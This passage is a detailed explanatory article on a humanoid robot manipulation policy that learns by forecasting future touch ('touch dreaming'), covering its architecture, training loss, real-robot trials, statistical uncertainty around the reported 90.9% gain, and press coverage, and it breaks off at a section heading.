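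Niu and colleagues tested how far the robot could bend by changing one command at a time in simulation and keeping the others at their normal values. They stopped when the robot fell, became unstable or persistently failed to follow the command. The torso's height could range from 0.33 to 0.80 metres, and its pitch from 53 degrees backward to 81 degrees forward. The torso could twist 86 degrees one way and 77 the other, but lean sideways only 22 degrees one way and 20 the other, about half the range of sideways commands used in training.

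Li and colleagues measured about 27 degrees of sideways lean in each direction for AMO, which bends one leg slightly to tilt the hips. AMO can also bend forward 90 degrees. The new controller leans further back than AMO and squats below AMO's lowest reported height of 0.4 metres. The two teams measured their limits slightly differently. The sweep changed only one command at a time, so it did not measure limits for combinations, such as twisting while squatting.

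### From the operator's movements to robot commands

To record a demonstration, an operator wears a virtual-reality headset and moves as the robot should move. The system tracks the operator's head, wrists and fingers and converts their positions into the robot's frame of reference. It uses these to calculate the torso's angles and height, a position and orientation for each wrist, and targets for the fingers. The operator steers the robot's walking with a joystick and so doesn't have to walk while wearing the headset.

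Three components then turn these commands into joint positions. The lower-body controller handles the legs and waist. A second program uses inverse kinematics to calculate the arm joint angles that would bring each wrist to its target position and orientation. The third, based on an earlier method called DexPilot, searches for finger joint angles that keep the distances between the robot's fingertips consistent with the operator's. Copying the operator's finger angles directly would work poorly because the robot's fingers have different proportions, so a pinch that closes on the human hand might stay open on the robot's.

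The recordings pair the images, proprioception, hand-joint forces and tactile signals with the operator's commands. As with ACT's leader arms, the gap between the commanded and actual positions carries some information about force. However, Niu and colleagues describe no way for the operator to feel the contact. Brooks's complaint about teleoperation applies in part, because the operator apparently had to judge touch by eye even though the robot recorded it.

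When the robot acts on its own, the policy takes the operator's place and sends the same kinds of command 30 times a second. The lower-body controller, the inverse kinematics and the hand program each run 50 times a second, so the legs get a new correction every 20 milliseconds, while a new command arrives only every 33 milliseconds. When the block drops into the slot, the lower-body controller can start to restore the robot's balance before the policy reacts.

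People swing their arms to catch their balance, but with the work split this way, the robot's arms follow the wrist targets and don't move to help the legs. Li and colleagues describe the same limitation in AMO and suggest using information about the robot's balance to control the arms.

### The demonstrations and the failing hand

The team recorded 709 demonstrations, lasting a little over four and a half hours in total: 193 of inserting the T-shaped block, 150 of shelving a book, 141 of folding a towel, 153 of scooping cat litter and 72 of serving tea. Each task has about an hour of recordings, except serving tea, which has about 40 minutes. On average, an insertion took about 19 seconds and a tea service about 33.

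This dataset is small, though not unusually so for imitation learning. Zhao and colleagues taught some of their tasks from 50 recordings, and Li and colleagues also used 50 per task for a G1 that picked up a paper bag or threw away a bottle. Every touch-dreaming task except tea serving had nearly three times that many or more. Tea serving, which had the least data, is also the only one of the five tasks in which the robot walks, so it makes the most use of the joystick commands.

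The robot's left hand had intermittent communication failures while the researchers filmed most of the litter-scooping videos, and it went offline completely shortly afterwards, according to a note on their project page, Humanoid Touch Dream. In their paper, they thank a colleague for helping to repair the hands.

One failing hand is weak evidence about how long such hands last. The fault could have been in a cable or circuit board rather than in the fingers or their touch sensors, and the team does not report how many hours the hand had worked. The 709 demonstrations and the 300 runs in the main trials add up to about 1,000 uses. That would be light work in a factory, though practice, discarded recordings and earlier projects may have added to the wear. It is also unclear whether the fault affected any scored trials. A broken connection can cut off a policy's tactile and force inputs as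 well as its control of the fingers.

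## How touch dreaming trains the policy

Niu and colleagues train the policy on examples taken from moments throughout the demonstrations. Each example contains everything the robot sensed at a moment *t*, the operator's commands over the next *h* steps, and the hand-joint forces and tactile signals over the next τ steps. The policy receives only the sensor readings at *t* and has to predict the rest.

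Suppose the robot is holding the T-shaped block a few millimetres above its slot at *t*. If steps are 1/30 of a second apart and *h* and τ are both 15 (numbers chosen only for illustration), the example covers the next half-second. In that time the operator lowers the block, a corner catches the rim, and the pressure on two fingertips jumps. The policy has to use readings taken before the contact to predict the downward movement, the extra load on the finger joints and the change in touch.

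### From sensor readings to tokens

HTD has a separate encoder for each kind of input. The head camera and the two wrist cameras each have their own encoder, built on ResNet, a standard image-recognition network. The team started with a pretrained ResNet and trained it further on the demonstrations. Much smaller networks encode proprioception and hand-joint forces. The team designed a tactile encoder that processes each of the five fingers and the palm separately.

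For each finger, the encoder arranges the readings from each region, such as the fingertip, as a small two-dimensional map. It then applies a convolution, which slides a small grid of weights across the map and computes a response at each position. A ridge of pressure produces much the same response wherever it falls on the map, so the network doesn't have to learn to recognize the ridge separately at each position. Small regions pass through one convolutional layer and larger ones through two. The encoder then shrinks the results to a common size, joins the finger's regions together, and compresses them into one short list of numbers.

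HTD gives each finger its own tokens instead of compressing all 1,062 readings from a hand into a single list at the start. When the corner of the block catches the rim, the pressure may change only at the thumb and index finger. With separate tokens, the rest of the network can draw on those two fingers and give the others little weight. This reasoning is plausible, but Niu and colleagues did not test HTD with a whole-hand encoder, so it is unknown how much the separation helps.

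Each encoder produces a sequence of features, which can be long, especially for a camera image. HTD condenses it into a fixed number of tokens using learned "slots". Each slot scores the features and mixes them into a token, much as a Transformer mixes tokens. In the usual formula, a feature's weight is proportional to exp(score), so if three features score 2, 0 and 0, the first supplies about 79% of the token and the others about 11% each. During training, the slots learn which features to score highly.

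Condensing the input saves computation, because a Transformer compares every token with every other. Reducing a thousand features to a hundred tokens would cut the comparisons from a million to ten thousand. Condensing also lets the designers choose how many tokens each sense gets, so an image doesn't have to take up a larger share of the input in proportion to how much more data it contains than a fingertip reading.

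### The shared Transformer and its heads

The tokens from all the senses then enter one shared Transformer, which has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder mixes the tokens, so a token for the thumb can include information from the wrist camera's view of the block. The decoder produces a fixed set of output tokens. Each starts as a learned query and gathers information from the mixed input. Some output tokens are for the wrists, and others are for the torso, the walking speed or the hands.

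Small networks called heads turn the output tokens into predictions. Separate action heads predict the position and orientation of the wrists, the angles and height of the torso, the hand actions, and, in tasks that need them, the walking speed and turning rate. Each action head predicts a whole action chunk.

Separate heads give the small outputs more weight in training. Suppose a complete action had 40 numbers, three of which controlled walking and turning. If a single head predicted all 40 and training averaged the error over them, walking would account for 7.5% of the total when every number was equally wrong. With four heads, each averaging its own error before training adds the four together, walking would account for 25%. A robot carrying tea to a table depends heavily on those three numbers. The walking head also has its own output tokens, so walking doesn't share token capacity with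 the fingers.

The dream heads predict future hand-joint forces and future latents for each finger and palm. They take as input the output tokens of every action group, including those for the torso and walking. They get no direct sensor input, so any information about the present contact has to reach them through tokens that the action heads also use. For example, if the wrist tokens contain no information about the grip on the block, a better touch forecast may require the shared Transformer to add it.

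The dream heads also receive no proposed action, so they forecast what the hands will feel if the task continues roughly as it did in the demonstrations. A planner would need to predict how touch would change if the robot acted differently, such as by moving left instead of right. *ForeTac* (2026) describes a network that takes a candidate action chunk as input and predicts the touch that would follow.

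### The total loss

Training needs a single number to reduce, called the loss. For HTD, it is

*L* = *A*₁ + *A*₂ + *A*₃ + *A*₄ + λ*F* + μ*Z*

*A*₁ to *A*₄ are the errors in the predicted actions for the wrists, torso, walking and hands. *A*₃ can be left out in a task without walking. *F* is the error in the predicted hand-joint forces, and *Z* is the error in the predicted tactile latents. The weights λ and μ set how much the two touch errors count compared with the action errors. If both weights are zero, the training is just behavioral cloning.

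For the action errors, training applies a function called smooth L1 to the difference between each predicted command *â* and the operator's command *a*, then averages the result over the *h* steps of the chunk and all the examples in the batch. It computes *F* the same way from the predicted force *f̂* and the recorded force *f* over the τ future steps. In its usual form, smooth L1 turns a difference *e* into *e*²/2 if *e* lies between −1 and 1, and into |*e*| − 1/2 otherwise. A difference of 0.1 becomes 0.005 and a difference of 10 becomes 9.5, whereas *e*²/2 would turn 10 into 50. Forces can spike when a block hits a rim, and with a purely squared error a few spikes could dominate a batch.

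The loss terms affect one another through the shared Transformer. Each training step computes the gradient, which shows how much *L* would rise or fall if each weight increased slightly. It then changes each weight slightly in the direction that lowers *L*. For a weight in the shared Transformer, the gradient is the sum of contributions from the action, force and latent terms.

A single weight *b*, for example, might control how strongly the present fingertip pressure influences the output tokens. While the robot carries the block across the table, the camera images are enough to predict the operator's next movements. Changing *b* then barely affects the action errors, so their gradient with respect to *b* might be 0.001. The force on the fingers a moment later depends heavily on how hard they are gripping now, so the gradient of *F* might be −0.2. If λ is 0.5, the total gradient, ignoring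 the latents, is 0.001 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = −0.099. A training step that multiplies this by −0.01 raises *b* by about 0.001. Behavioral cloning alone would have lowered it by 0.00001.

By the time the block reaches the slot, the output tokens may therefore carry pressure information that the action heads can use. The loss doesn't require the action heads to use this information, so they learn to use it only if it helps them match the operator's actions.

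Forecasting touch also trains the policy to connect vision with touch. Just before contact, the fingers carry only the steady load of the block, so the current touch readings can't show when the rim will push back. The camera images can, because they show the gap closing. To predict the jump in force, the Transformer has to learn which views come before a contact. The camera encoders might not learn this from matching the operator's movements alone.

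If the weights on the extra terms, λ and μ, are too large, the network may use most of its capacity for forecasting touch and so copy the operator less accurately. If they are too small, the forecasts have little effect on what it learns. Niu and colleagues don't publish either weight, or the values of *h*, τ and two other settings described below, so another laboratory repeating the training would have to find workable values by experiment.

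### Direction and length

A tactile latent is a list of numbers, so it can be treated as an arrow with a direction and a length. For one future step, with *ẑ* as the predicted latent and *z* as the target, the error is

1 − cos(*ẑ*, *z*) + β · ℓ(‖*ẑ*‖ − ‖*z*‖)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, found by multiplying the two lists number by number, adding up the products, and dividing by both lengths. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite ways. The double bars stand for length, ℓ is smooth L1, and β sets how much a difference in length counts. *Z* averages this error over the τ future steps and all the examples.

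A made-up example with two-number latents shows why both parts are necessary. Suppose the prediction is (3, 4) and the target is (6, 8). The products add up to 18 + 32 = 50 and the lengths are 5 and 10, so the cosine is 50/(5 × 10) = 1. The direction error is zero even though the prediction is only half as long as it should be. The second part penalizes the length difference of 5. Smooth L1 gives 4.5, and multiplying by β = 0.1 gives an error of 0.45. A prediction of (8, 6) has the right length, but its cosine with the target is 96/100, which leaves a direction error of 0.04.

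If the encoder only multiplied each pressure by a fixed weight and added the results, pressing twice as hard in the same places would double the latent's length and leave its direction unchanged. HTD's encoder is more complicated, so direction only approximately represents where the hand feels contact, and length how strongly. Niu and colleagues give a more technical reason for the second part of the loss. Without it, the policy could minimize the cosine term with predictions of length one, whatever the true length.

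An ordinary squared distance would also combine direction and length, but in a less convenient way. The squared distance between *ẑ* and *z* equals

(‖*ẑ*‖ − ‖*z*‖)² + 2‖*ẑ*‖‖*z*‖(1 − cos(*ẑ*, *z*))

The direction error is therefore multiplied by both lengths. The prediction (8, 6) is at a squared distance of 8 from (6, 8). Dividing every number by ten leaves the directions unchanged but reduces the squared distance to 0.08. Training on squared distance would thus do little to correct the direction of short latents. With the cosine, direction counts equally at every length, so a weak contact that produces a short latent still affects what the network learns.

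The average also gives every future step the same weight, even though most of the targets during a long carry describe an unchanging grip. OmniVTA puts extra weight on the places where the touch signal changes quickly, but the touch-dreaming loss does not.

### Why raw pressure readings make a poor target

If the policy instead predicted the 1,062 pressure readings of each hand directly, it could get most of them right while missing the contact that matters. Most readings are close to zero at any moment, because a hand usually touches things in only a few places. If a contact presses 20 of the sensors, a forecast of no contact is still right for 1,042 of the 1,062 readings, or 98%.

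Noise makes this worse. Suppose 20 sensors are pressed and each reads 1,000. A forecast of no contact has a total error of 20,000 on those sensors. If the other 1,042 readings fluctuate by 20 on average, they add another 20,840, so more than half of the total error comes from noise.

Training on raw readings also penalises forecasts that are nearly right. If one sensor on a fingertip reads 1,000 and the rest read zero, a forecast of zero everywhere has an error of 1,000. A forecast that puts the same contact on the neighbouring sensor has an error of 2,000, because it is wrong by 1,000 at both sensors. When the exact position is uncertain, training therefore favours a forecast of little or no contact over one that is a millimetre or two off.

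A small shift in the contact's position usually changes the latent only a little, because the encoder condenses each map before compressing it. The encoder can also leave out noise that doesn't help with any of the predictions. Latent targets did better than raw ones in the team's trials, and *ReTouch* (2026) also predicts latents without reconstructing every reading. The policy predicts hand-joint forces directly because there is only one reading per joint.

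### The target encoder and the danger of collapse

DreamTacVLA and *ForeTac* take their target latents from a frozen encoder trained beforehand on touch data. HTD instead takes its targets from a copy of the touch encoder that the policy is still learning, which could cause training to fail badly.

As with I-JEPA, the encoder could give every input the same latent, a failure called collapse. The forecasts would then be perfectly accurate but useless.

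A simple case shows how training could lead there. Suppose the robot can't tell from its current readings whether its finger will be touching the block in half a second, and both outcomes are equally likely. The encoder turns "no contact" into 0 and "contact" into *w*. With a squared error, the best prediction is *w*/2, and the error is *w*²/4 whichever outcome follows. Shrinking *w* from 2 to 1 cuts the error from 1 to 0.25, and setting *w* to 0 removes it. The robot is no better at predicting contact, and the error is zero only because the encoder now gives both outcomes the same value. HTD uses a different loss, but it also falls to zero when every latent is the same.

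Like I-JEPA, HTD prevents this shortcut by stopping the gradient at the target. Training then treats the target latent as a fixed number, even though an encoder produced it. In the example, *w* stays the same, and the forecast settles at *w*/2 with an error of *w*²/4. Training can reduce that error only by finding something in the robot's readings that helps tell the two outcomes apart, such as the gap in the camera image.

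The EMA target encoder, the copy that produces the targets, starts with the same weights as the policy's own touch encoder. After every training step, it moves towards the current version of that encoder by I-JEPA's moving-average rule, with a decay α between 0 and 1. With α at 0.99, each step closes 1% of the gap between the two. If the policy's encoder stopped changing, the target encoder would close about 63% of the gap in 100 steps (1 − 0.99^100). In practice the policy's encoder keeps changing, and if it changed at a steady rate, the target encoder would follow about 100 steps behind.

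The delay keeps the targets fairly steady. If α were 0, the target encoder would match the policy's encoder after every step, so the targets would shift whenever the policy's encoder changed. If α were 1, the target encoder would never change, and the policy would spend all of training predicting the output of an untrained network. Even an untrained encoder usually gives different latents for different touches, so the early targets are crude but still carry some information about touch. They improve as the policy's encoder learns which differences in touch matter.

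These measures don't rule out collapse completely. The target encoder follows the policy's encoder, so if the policy's encoder drifted towards giving every touch the same latent, the targets would eventually become identical too. The rest of the loss discourages this. Choosing the right action sometimes depends on touch, and the policy also has to forecast the hand-joint forces, which are recorded values that no encoder can change. An encoder that distinguishes a firm grip from a loose one helps the policy forecast those forces well.

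Niu and colleagues write that the latents would collapse without the target encoder, but they report no experiment that shows this. It is therefore unclear how much of the protection against collapse comes from the slow copy and how much from the other terms. A frozen encoder would avoid this problem because training the policy wouldn't change it, but it would first need pretraining, probably on touch recordings from the same kind of hand.

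HTD's targets come from its own copy, the target encoder, so it learns everything in a single stage. At each step, the target encoder turns the recorded future touch into latents, and the policy predicts actions and touch from the present readings. Training then computes the loss, adjusts the policy, and moves the target encoder slightly towards the policy. Unlike ViTacFormer's policy, HTD's action heads never receive the touch forecasts, so poor early forecasts can't directly affect the actions and training needs no special order.

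### What runs when the robot acts

The target encoder and the dream heads are used only during training. The target encoder needs recordings of future touch, which a robot doesn't have while it is working. The robot passes its camera images, joint positions, hand-joint forces and tactile signals through the encoders and the shared Transformer, then carries out the actions that the action heads predict.

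The present touch is still an input, so the robot can respond when a corner of the block catches the rim. The forecasts changed only the network's weights. If the team had trained the same network with λ and μ at zero, it would read the same sensors and do the same amount of computation for each action. Touch dreaming adds computation only during training, whereas DreamTacVLA runs its policy twice for every action.

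The predictions of touch and force serve only for training, but press accounts suggest otherwise. In *Do Androids Dream of Tactile Data?*, Bild describes a model that predicts its next actions and how touch and force will develop during a task, but he doesn't mention this limit. A reader could easily picture a robot that imagines the feel of a cup before reaching for it. The researchers' own wording encourages this, since they write that the model "imagines" the touch to come.

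ViTacFormer and DreamTacVLA use a touch forecast to choose their actions, and *ReTouch* keeps refining its forecast from the latest touch readings while the robot moves. *Dream-Tac* (2026) models future images, future touch and actions in one sequence of latents. HTD, by contrast, has no touch forecast to compare with its readings while the robot works. If a cup starts to slip, the robot has to detect the slip from its current readings.

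Niu and colleagues ran the dream heads to compare predicted and actual touch during tea serving and towel folding. The predicted hand-joint forces followed the timing and size of the real contacts. The predicted latents stayed close to the real ones during steady contact and diverged briefly when contact changed abruptly. The researchers expected the divergence because a forecast covers a whole chunk and can't account for a surprise halfway through.

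Niu and colleagues also displayed the latents as coloured maps. When contact was light, the maps looked similar across fingers and tasks. Firm contact produced strong, distinct patterns, and fingers in similar contact had similar patterns. They conclude that the latents filter out much of the noise in the raw readings while keeping information about contact.

The comparison is weaker evidence of prediction than it looks, because a robot carrying two cups holds them steadily, as a person would, and a forecast that only repeated the present touch would also be accurate for most of the walk. If the policy makes a new forecast for every chunk, repeating the latest reading would even follow the rise and fall of the forces, with a short delay. Niu and colleagues don't compare their forecasts with such a simple rule. An accurate forecast also wouldn't prove that the action heads use the same information,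 which only trials on the robot can test.

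## The April 2026 trials and what the 90.9% figure means

Niu and colleagues tested HTD on the real humanoid in five tasks, with 20 trials of each, and ran two versions of ACT the same number of times. HTD completed 63 of 100 trials, while ACT completed 33, counting whichever version did better on each task. The 90.9% in the press reports is the relative gain from 33 to 63.

### The five tasks

In the insertion task, the robot picks up a T-shaped block from a table and fits it into a T-shaped base. Before each trial, the researchers placed the block at random within a set region but kept the base fixed. A policy could therefore learn where the slot is, but it still had to adjust for slight differences in how the block sat in the hand after each grasp. The block's angle matters too. If the bar of the T were 10 cm long and the 3.5 mm of clearance were the total gap, the block could turn only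 about 2 degrees (3.5/100 radians) before its corners caught.

The second task is to put a hardcover book on a shelf. The robot can't easily get its fingers under a book that lies flat, so it first pushes the book gently until one side sticks out far enough past the edge of the table to grip. If it pushes more than half of the book past the edge, the book falls. The team used two different books and varied their starting positions.

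For towel folding, the towel also started at a random place, in one of three initial folds. Cloth is hard to handle because it has no fixed shape. A crooked first fold changes the shape the robot has to fold next, so errors build up.

In the litter task, the robot squats to pick up a scoop from the ground, scoops 3D-printed litter out of a box, and tips it into a trash bin. The researchers spread the litter at random and varied the bin's position on the right side of the box. They placed the scoop at a random spot near the left edge, in one of two poses. Once the robot is holding the scoop, its touch sensors can register the litter only through the handle.

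In tea serving, the robot walks to a bar, picks up two cups, carries them to a nearby table, stops, and puts both down. The cups' positions on the bar varied. The robot uses both hands to carry the cups, and it must get both onto the table to complete the task.

A trial counted as a success only if the robot completed the whole task. The researchers also gave each trial a task score that included credit for partial progress, so a robot that grasped both cups but never reached the table would fail the trial and still earn some points.

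### What HTD was up against

One version of ACT received camera images and proprioception, and the other also received the hand-joint forces and tactile signals. Neither had the encoder that ACT normally uses in training to compress the operator's actions into the latent *z*. Niu and colleagues write that ACT worked better without the encoder, which suggests they made some effort to find a good baseline, but they give no figures for that comparison.

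HTD beat both versions on all five tasks, in both success rate and task score. Its advantage was smallest on the book task. Niu and colleagues suggest that this task depends more on what the cameras can see, and that the book's starting position varied less than the other objects'. The gain in tea serving probably has more to do with how HTD produces walking commands than with touch.

Giving ACT the touch readings helped on only some of the tasks. Heng and colleagues found a clearer benefit when they added touch to ACT on their own robot. The humanoid's touch signal is far larger than that robot's and may be harder to learn from with a few hours of demonstrations. This is only a guess, because the tasks and the robots also differ.

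HTD also differs from ACT in having separate encoders and action heads, so the 90.9% is the gain from the whole policy, not from predicting touch alone.

### From the percentage back to the trials

Niu and colleagues report that the success rate rose by 30.0 percentage points, a relative gain of about 90.9%. A relative gain is the increase divided by the old rate, so the old rate must have been 30.0/0.909, or 33.0%, and the new one 63.0%. Each of the five tasks had 20 trials, so the average success rate across tasks equals the share of all 100 trials that succeeded. That means 33 successes at the old rate and 63 at the new one.

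The same calculation works for the task score, where the gain was 17.9 points, or 31.1%.

| Measure | Better ACT version | HTD | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 33% | 63% | 30.0 | 90.9% |
| Task score | about 57.6% | about 75.5% | 17.9 | 31.1% |

The relative gain is large partly because the baseline is low. A rise from 60% to 90% would also be 30 points, but the relative gain would be only 50%. ACT failed 67 times and HTD 37 times, a 45% reduction in failures. Of these figures, the 30-point gain is the least likely to mislead. If the robot attempted each of the five tasks once, HTD would complete about three on average, and ACT one or two.

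HTD still failed in more than a third of its trials. A 63% success rate is respectable for a research robot that has to squat, walk and use ten fingers, but it would be hard to live with in a home. At that rate, the chance of three successes in a row is 0.63³, or 25%.

HTD failed much less often than ACT, but the task scores suggest that when it did fail, it got no further through the task than ACT did. If every completed trial earned full marks, HTD's 63 successes contributed 63 points to its average score of 75.5. The other 12.5 points came from its 37 failures, which earned about 34% of full marks on average. The same calculation for ACT gives about 37%, though this is approximate because the ACT version with the better score on a task may not be the one with more successes.

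HTD would produce that pattern if it were somewhat more reliable at each stage of a task. Suppose every task had four stages worth equal marks, a failure at any stage ended the trial, and the policy had the same chance of success at each stage. To complete 33% of trials, it would need to succeed at 76% of the stages it reached, because 0.76⁴ is about 0.33. To complete 63%, it would need to succeed at 89%. The average task scores would then be about 52% and 76%, not far from the actual 57.6% and 75.5%. The real tasks are messier, but the example shows how a moderate improvement at each stage can almost double the number of completed tasks.

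### Choosing the better ACT version for each task

According to the preprint's abstract, the comparison uses the stronger baseline for each task. ACT's 33 successes may therefore come from two policies, one that used touch and one that did not. Suppose that ACT without touch completed 8 of 20 trials on one task and 4 of 20 on another, while ACT with touch completed 5 and 7. Each version would have 12 successes in 40 trials, but taking the better one for each task would give 8 + 7 = 15.

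This method favours the baseline even when the two versions are equally good. If both had a true success rate of 30%, each would complete 6 of 20 trials on average, with the count typically varying by about two through chance. The larger of the two counts would average about 7.2, so the combined baseline would average about 36%.

HTD has no such advantage, since it has only one count per task. The researchers therefore chose the more cautious comparison on this point, and HTD's lead over either version of ACT alone was at least 30 points in these trials.

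### How much could be luck

Twenty trials are too few to measure a success rate precisely. If a robot succeeds in 10 of 20, its true success rate, the share it would complete over a very long series of trials, could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. This range is a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value 95% of the time.

The difference between two policies is more uncertain still, because chance affects both counts. Suppose that on one task ACT completed 7 of 20 trials and HTD 13 of 20, a gap of 30 points. The variance of a success rate *p* measured over *n* trials is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the variances of the two rates add up. The standard error of the gap is therefore

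√(0.35 × 0.65/20 + 0.65 × 0.35/20) ≈ 0.15

or 15 points. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so it would run from roughly 0 to 60 points. A gap of average size on a single task would barely count as evidence that HTD is better at that task, and a smaller one, as with the book, could easily be luck.

Combining the tasks gives a much more precise estimate. With 33 and 63 successes in 100 trials each, the standard error of the gap falls to 6.7 points, and the 95% interval runs from about 17 to 43 points. HTD also beat both versions of ACT on all five tasks. If the three policies were equally good, HTD would beat both on a given task at most a third of the time, and on all five at most once in 243, so luck is a poor explanation for the overall result.

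The size of the relative gain is much less certain, and "nearly double" is about as precise as the data allow. A standard 95% interval for the ratio of two success rates puts the gain between about 39% and 162%. One more ACT success, 34 instead of 33, would have lowered the headline figure to 85.3%, and one fewer would have raised it to 96.9%.

Niu and colleagues show standard errors for the task scores but not for the success rates. A range of one standard error either way contains the true value only about two-thirds of the time. Doubling the error bars in the charts gives roughly a 95% interval, which is a better basis for comparing the policies.

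These intervals account for chance variation between trials but not between training runs. A network starts with random weights and sees its examples in a random order, so two training runs on the same demonstrations can produce policies of different quality. Niu and colleagues do not describe training each policy several times. If they trained each one once, some of the gap between HTD and ACT could come from a good run for HTD or a bad one for ACT, and more trials with the same policies would not reveal this.

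The way the trials were run could also have affected the results. The researchers reset the objects by hand before each trial, and someone had to judge how much credit to give a failed task. They don't say whether that person knew which policy was running, or whether they alternated the policies or finished testing one before starting the next. With alternation, a loosening joint or a failing hand would affect all the policies about equally. These effects probably can't account for the whole 30-point gap, but they could have made it several points larger or smaller.

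### What the trials left out

The trials compared HTD only with ACT, not with a VLA or any other large pretrained policy. A policy trained on many thousands of hours of data from other robots might fold the towel well from camera images alone, in which case touch dreaming would add less. But it might still fail at the T-shaped slot for the same reason as ACT, because the hand hides the contact.

The team did not test any earlier touch-forecasting methods either. ViTacFormer's policy uses its touch forecast to choose actions, so running it on the humanoid alongside HTD would have shown whether HTD loses anything by acting without one. ViTacFormer's own trials can't replace that comparison because they used fixed-base arms and different tasks.

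The reported variation was also limited. Object positions varied within set regions, and the towel, book and scoop came in two or three variants. Niu and colleagues report no trials in another room or with objects that were not in the demonstrations. Within a small region, a few hours of demonstrations can cover the possible starting positions closely. If the T-shaped block could start anywhere in a square 20 cm across, a new starting position would on average be only about 7 mm from one of the 193 in the demonstrations, ignoring the block's angle. A policy can do well under these conditions by making small adjustments to movements it has copied. A block of another shape would be a harder test, as would a slipperier cup whose weight and friction the robot could not judge from experience.

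Touch dreaming could improve or worsen a robot's performance on new objects. A policy that has learned how vision relates to touch may recognize a firm grip on an unfamiliar cup. But it learned to predict touch for a particular set of objects, and features that suit those objects may not suit others.

The results also don't show that one policy can do all five tasks. A household robot would need to switch from the towel task to the teacup task without someone loading a different model. Training on all the tasks together might help, because a grip learned on a cup could be useful for a scoop. But the tasks could also interfere with each other, since a small network has to share its capacity among very different movements.

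### How the press reported the result

In Hackster, Bild accurately reported a 90.9% "relative improvement in average success rate" over the baseline, ACT. He did not give the success rates, so his readers could not tell whether the robot had gone from 10% to 19% or from 50% to 95%. The preprint's abstract also gives only the relative figure, and the 30-point gain appears in the results.

PulseAugur's summary said that HTD improved success rates "by over 90% across various real-world manipulation tasks", leaving out the word "relative" and the comparison with ACT. A reader could wrongly conclude that the robot now succeeds more than 90% of the time, or that each task improved by that much. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small language model, wrote the summary by condensing two other sources. The abstract had already left out some of the information needed to interpret the figure, and the summaries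 left out more.

Bild's subheading credits touch dreaming with giving humanoids "human-like dexterity and reflexes", a stronger claim than any of the figures support. Niu and colleagues did not compare the robot's performance with a person's, and few adults would fail at more than a third of these chores. "Reflexes" is also a poor fit, because touch dreaming changes what the policy learns but does not make the robot respond faster to touch as it moves.

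### Next steps and released materials

According to Bild, the next step is to train on larger datasets that include both robot and human demonstrations. In the long term, the researchers hope to build humanoid systems that can adapt to different bodies, surroundings and kinds of physical contact. They also see possible uses in household chores and industrial work.

Human demonstrations would be much easier to collect than teleoperated ones, because they don't require a robot. Niu worked on a 2025 project that used human data to pretrain a manipulation policy for a four-legged robot. But ordinary video of people doesn't record what their hands felt. The policy could still learn movements from such video if the training loss left out the two touch terms. To learn about touch as well, it would need data from people wearing gloves with pressure sensors, and someone would have to work out how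 the glove readings correspond to those from a robot's hand.

Moving HTD to another robot is also a problem, because its touch encoder fits one particular hand. A hand with four fingers, or with cameras behind soft gel, would need a different encoder and probably new demonstrations. The shared Transformer could in principle stay the same, because it receives only tokens, but the April trials used a single humanoid and so didn't test this.

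The preprint directs readers to the project page for "open-source materials", but its abstract doesn't specify whether these include code, trained policies or the demonstrations. The page has videos of the robot doing all five tasks, and most of the videos play at normal speed. An interactive display plays head-camera footage of a run next to the predicted and recorded touch. Viewers can switch between the hand-joint forces, the tactile latents and the raw pressure readings.

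The display makes the latents look more changeable than they are because it rescales each number in a latent separately over the whole run, which magnifies small changes and small errors. The researchers point this out and use a minimum range so that inactive parts of the latent don't appear as strong contact.

The videos show how the robot moves, but a few filmed runs can't show how often it fails. To check the 63%, another laboratory would need a similar humanoid with similar hands, as well as the training settings missing from the preprint. Using only the demonstrations, researchers without a robot could still train the policy several times with touch dreaming and several times without it, then compare how well the policies predict recorded actions left out of training. That would show how much the results vary between training runs, but it could not replace the trials because it would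 not capture compounding error.

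## Which part of the system made the difference

HTD succeeded 30 more times than ACT in the main trials. Touch dreaming could have produced some of those extra successes, but so could HTD's separate encoders and action heads, because the trials introduced all of these changes at once. To find out how much touch contributed, Niu and colleagues also tested three reduced versions of HTD on two of the five tasks, inserting the T-shaped block and folding the towel.

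| Policy | Touch as input | Touch predicted in training | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT without touch | no | none | 5 |
| ACT with touch | yes | none | 5 |
| HTD without touch | no | none | 2 |
| HTD with touch as input only | yes | none | 2 |
| HTD predicting raw touch | yes | raw pressure readings | 2 |
| Full HTD | yes | latents and hand-joint forces | 5 |

The four HTD policies share one basic design, so comparing them with each other tests touch dreaming much more fairly than comparing them with ACT. This kind of experiment, which removes or swaps one part of a system to see what it contributes, is called an ablation.

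### Walking commands and the cups of tea

In tea serving, touch dreaming probably contributed little to the gain. ACT often picked up both cups, the step where touch should help most, and then failed to turn and move its body properly. Niu and colleagues think HTD did better because its walking commands have their own output tokens and head. ACT predicts those commands as a few numbers in one long list.

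This explanation fits the failures, but the team did not test it, since they did not try any of the reduced versions on the tea-serving task. A direct test would be to keep touch dreaming but have a single head predict all the commands. If that policy also picked up the cups and then got stuck, the separate heads would be the likely reason for HTD's success.

The answer could considerably change what the headline figure means. If 10 of the 30 extra successes came from tea serving, for example, a third of the gain would have little to do with touch. Litter scooping is also hard to interpret. HTD's lead was particularly large on this task, which requires both careful tool use and a deep squat. Touch dreaming may have helped with the scooping, but HTD's separate head for the torso may have helped with the squat.

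### Four versions of one policy

Niu and colleagues trained all four HTD policies with the same behavioral-cloning loss and changed only the touch inputs and the extra predictions. The simplest version used cameras and proprioception but no touch. Another received the tactile signal and the hand-joint forces but predicted nothing about future touch. A third predicted the future pressure readings themselves, and the full policy predicted their latents. The paper defines the third version only by its tactile target, which suggests that it also predicted the hand-joint forces, but does not say so explicitly.

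The full policy did best overall. Its success rate was 30% higher, in relative terms, than that of the version predicting raw touch readings. The paper shows the individual success rates only as bars in a chart, but each version had 20 trials on each task, or 40 in total. If the increase rounds to 30%, only five pairs of totals are possible: 13 successes against 10, 26 against 20, 30 against 23, 35 against 27, or 39 against 30. That means the full policy completed between three and nine more trials than the raw-touch version.

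If the counts were 26 successes against 20, the gap would be 15 percentage points, with a standard error of about 11 points and a 95% interval from about −6 to 36, so luck could explain the whole difference. If they were 39 against 30, the interval would run from about 8 to 37 points, and luck would be an unlikely explanation. Neither calculation accounts for differences between training runs, which could matter as much here as in the main trials.

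### How the revision narrowed the claim

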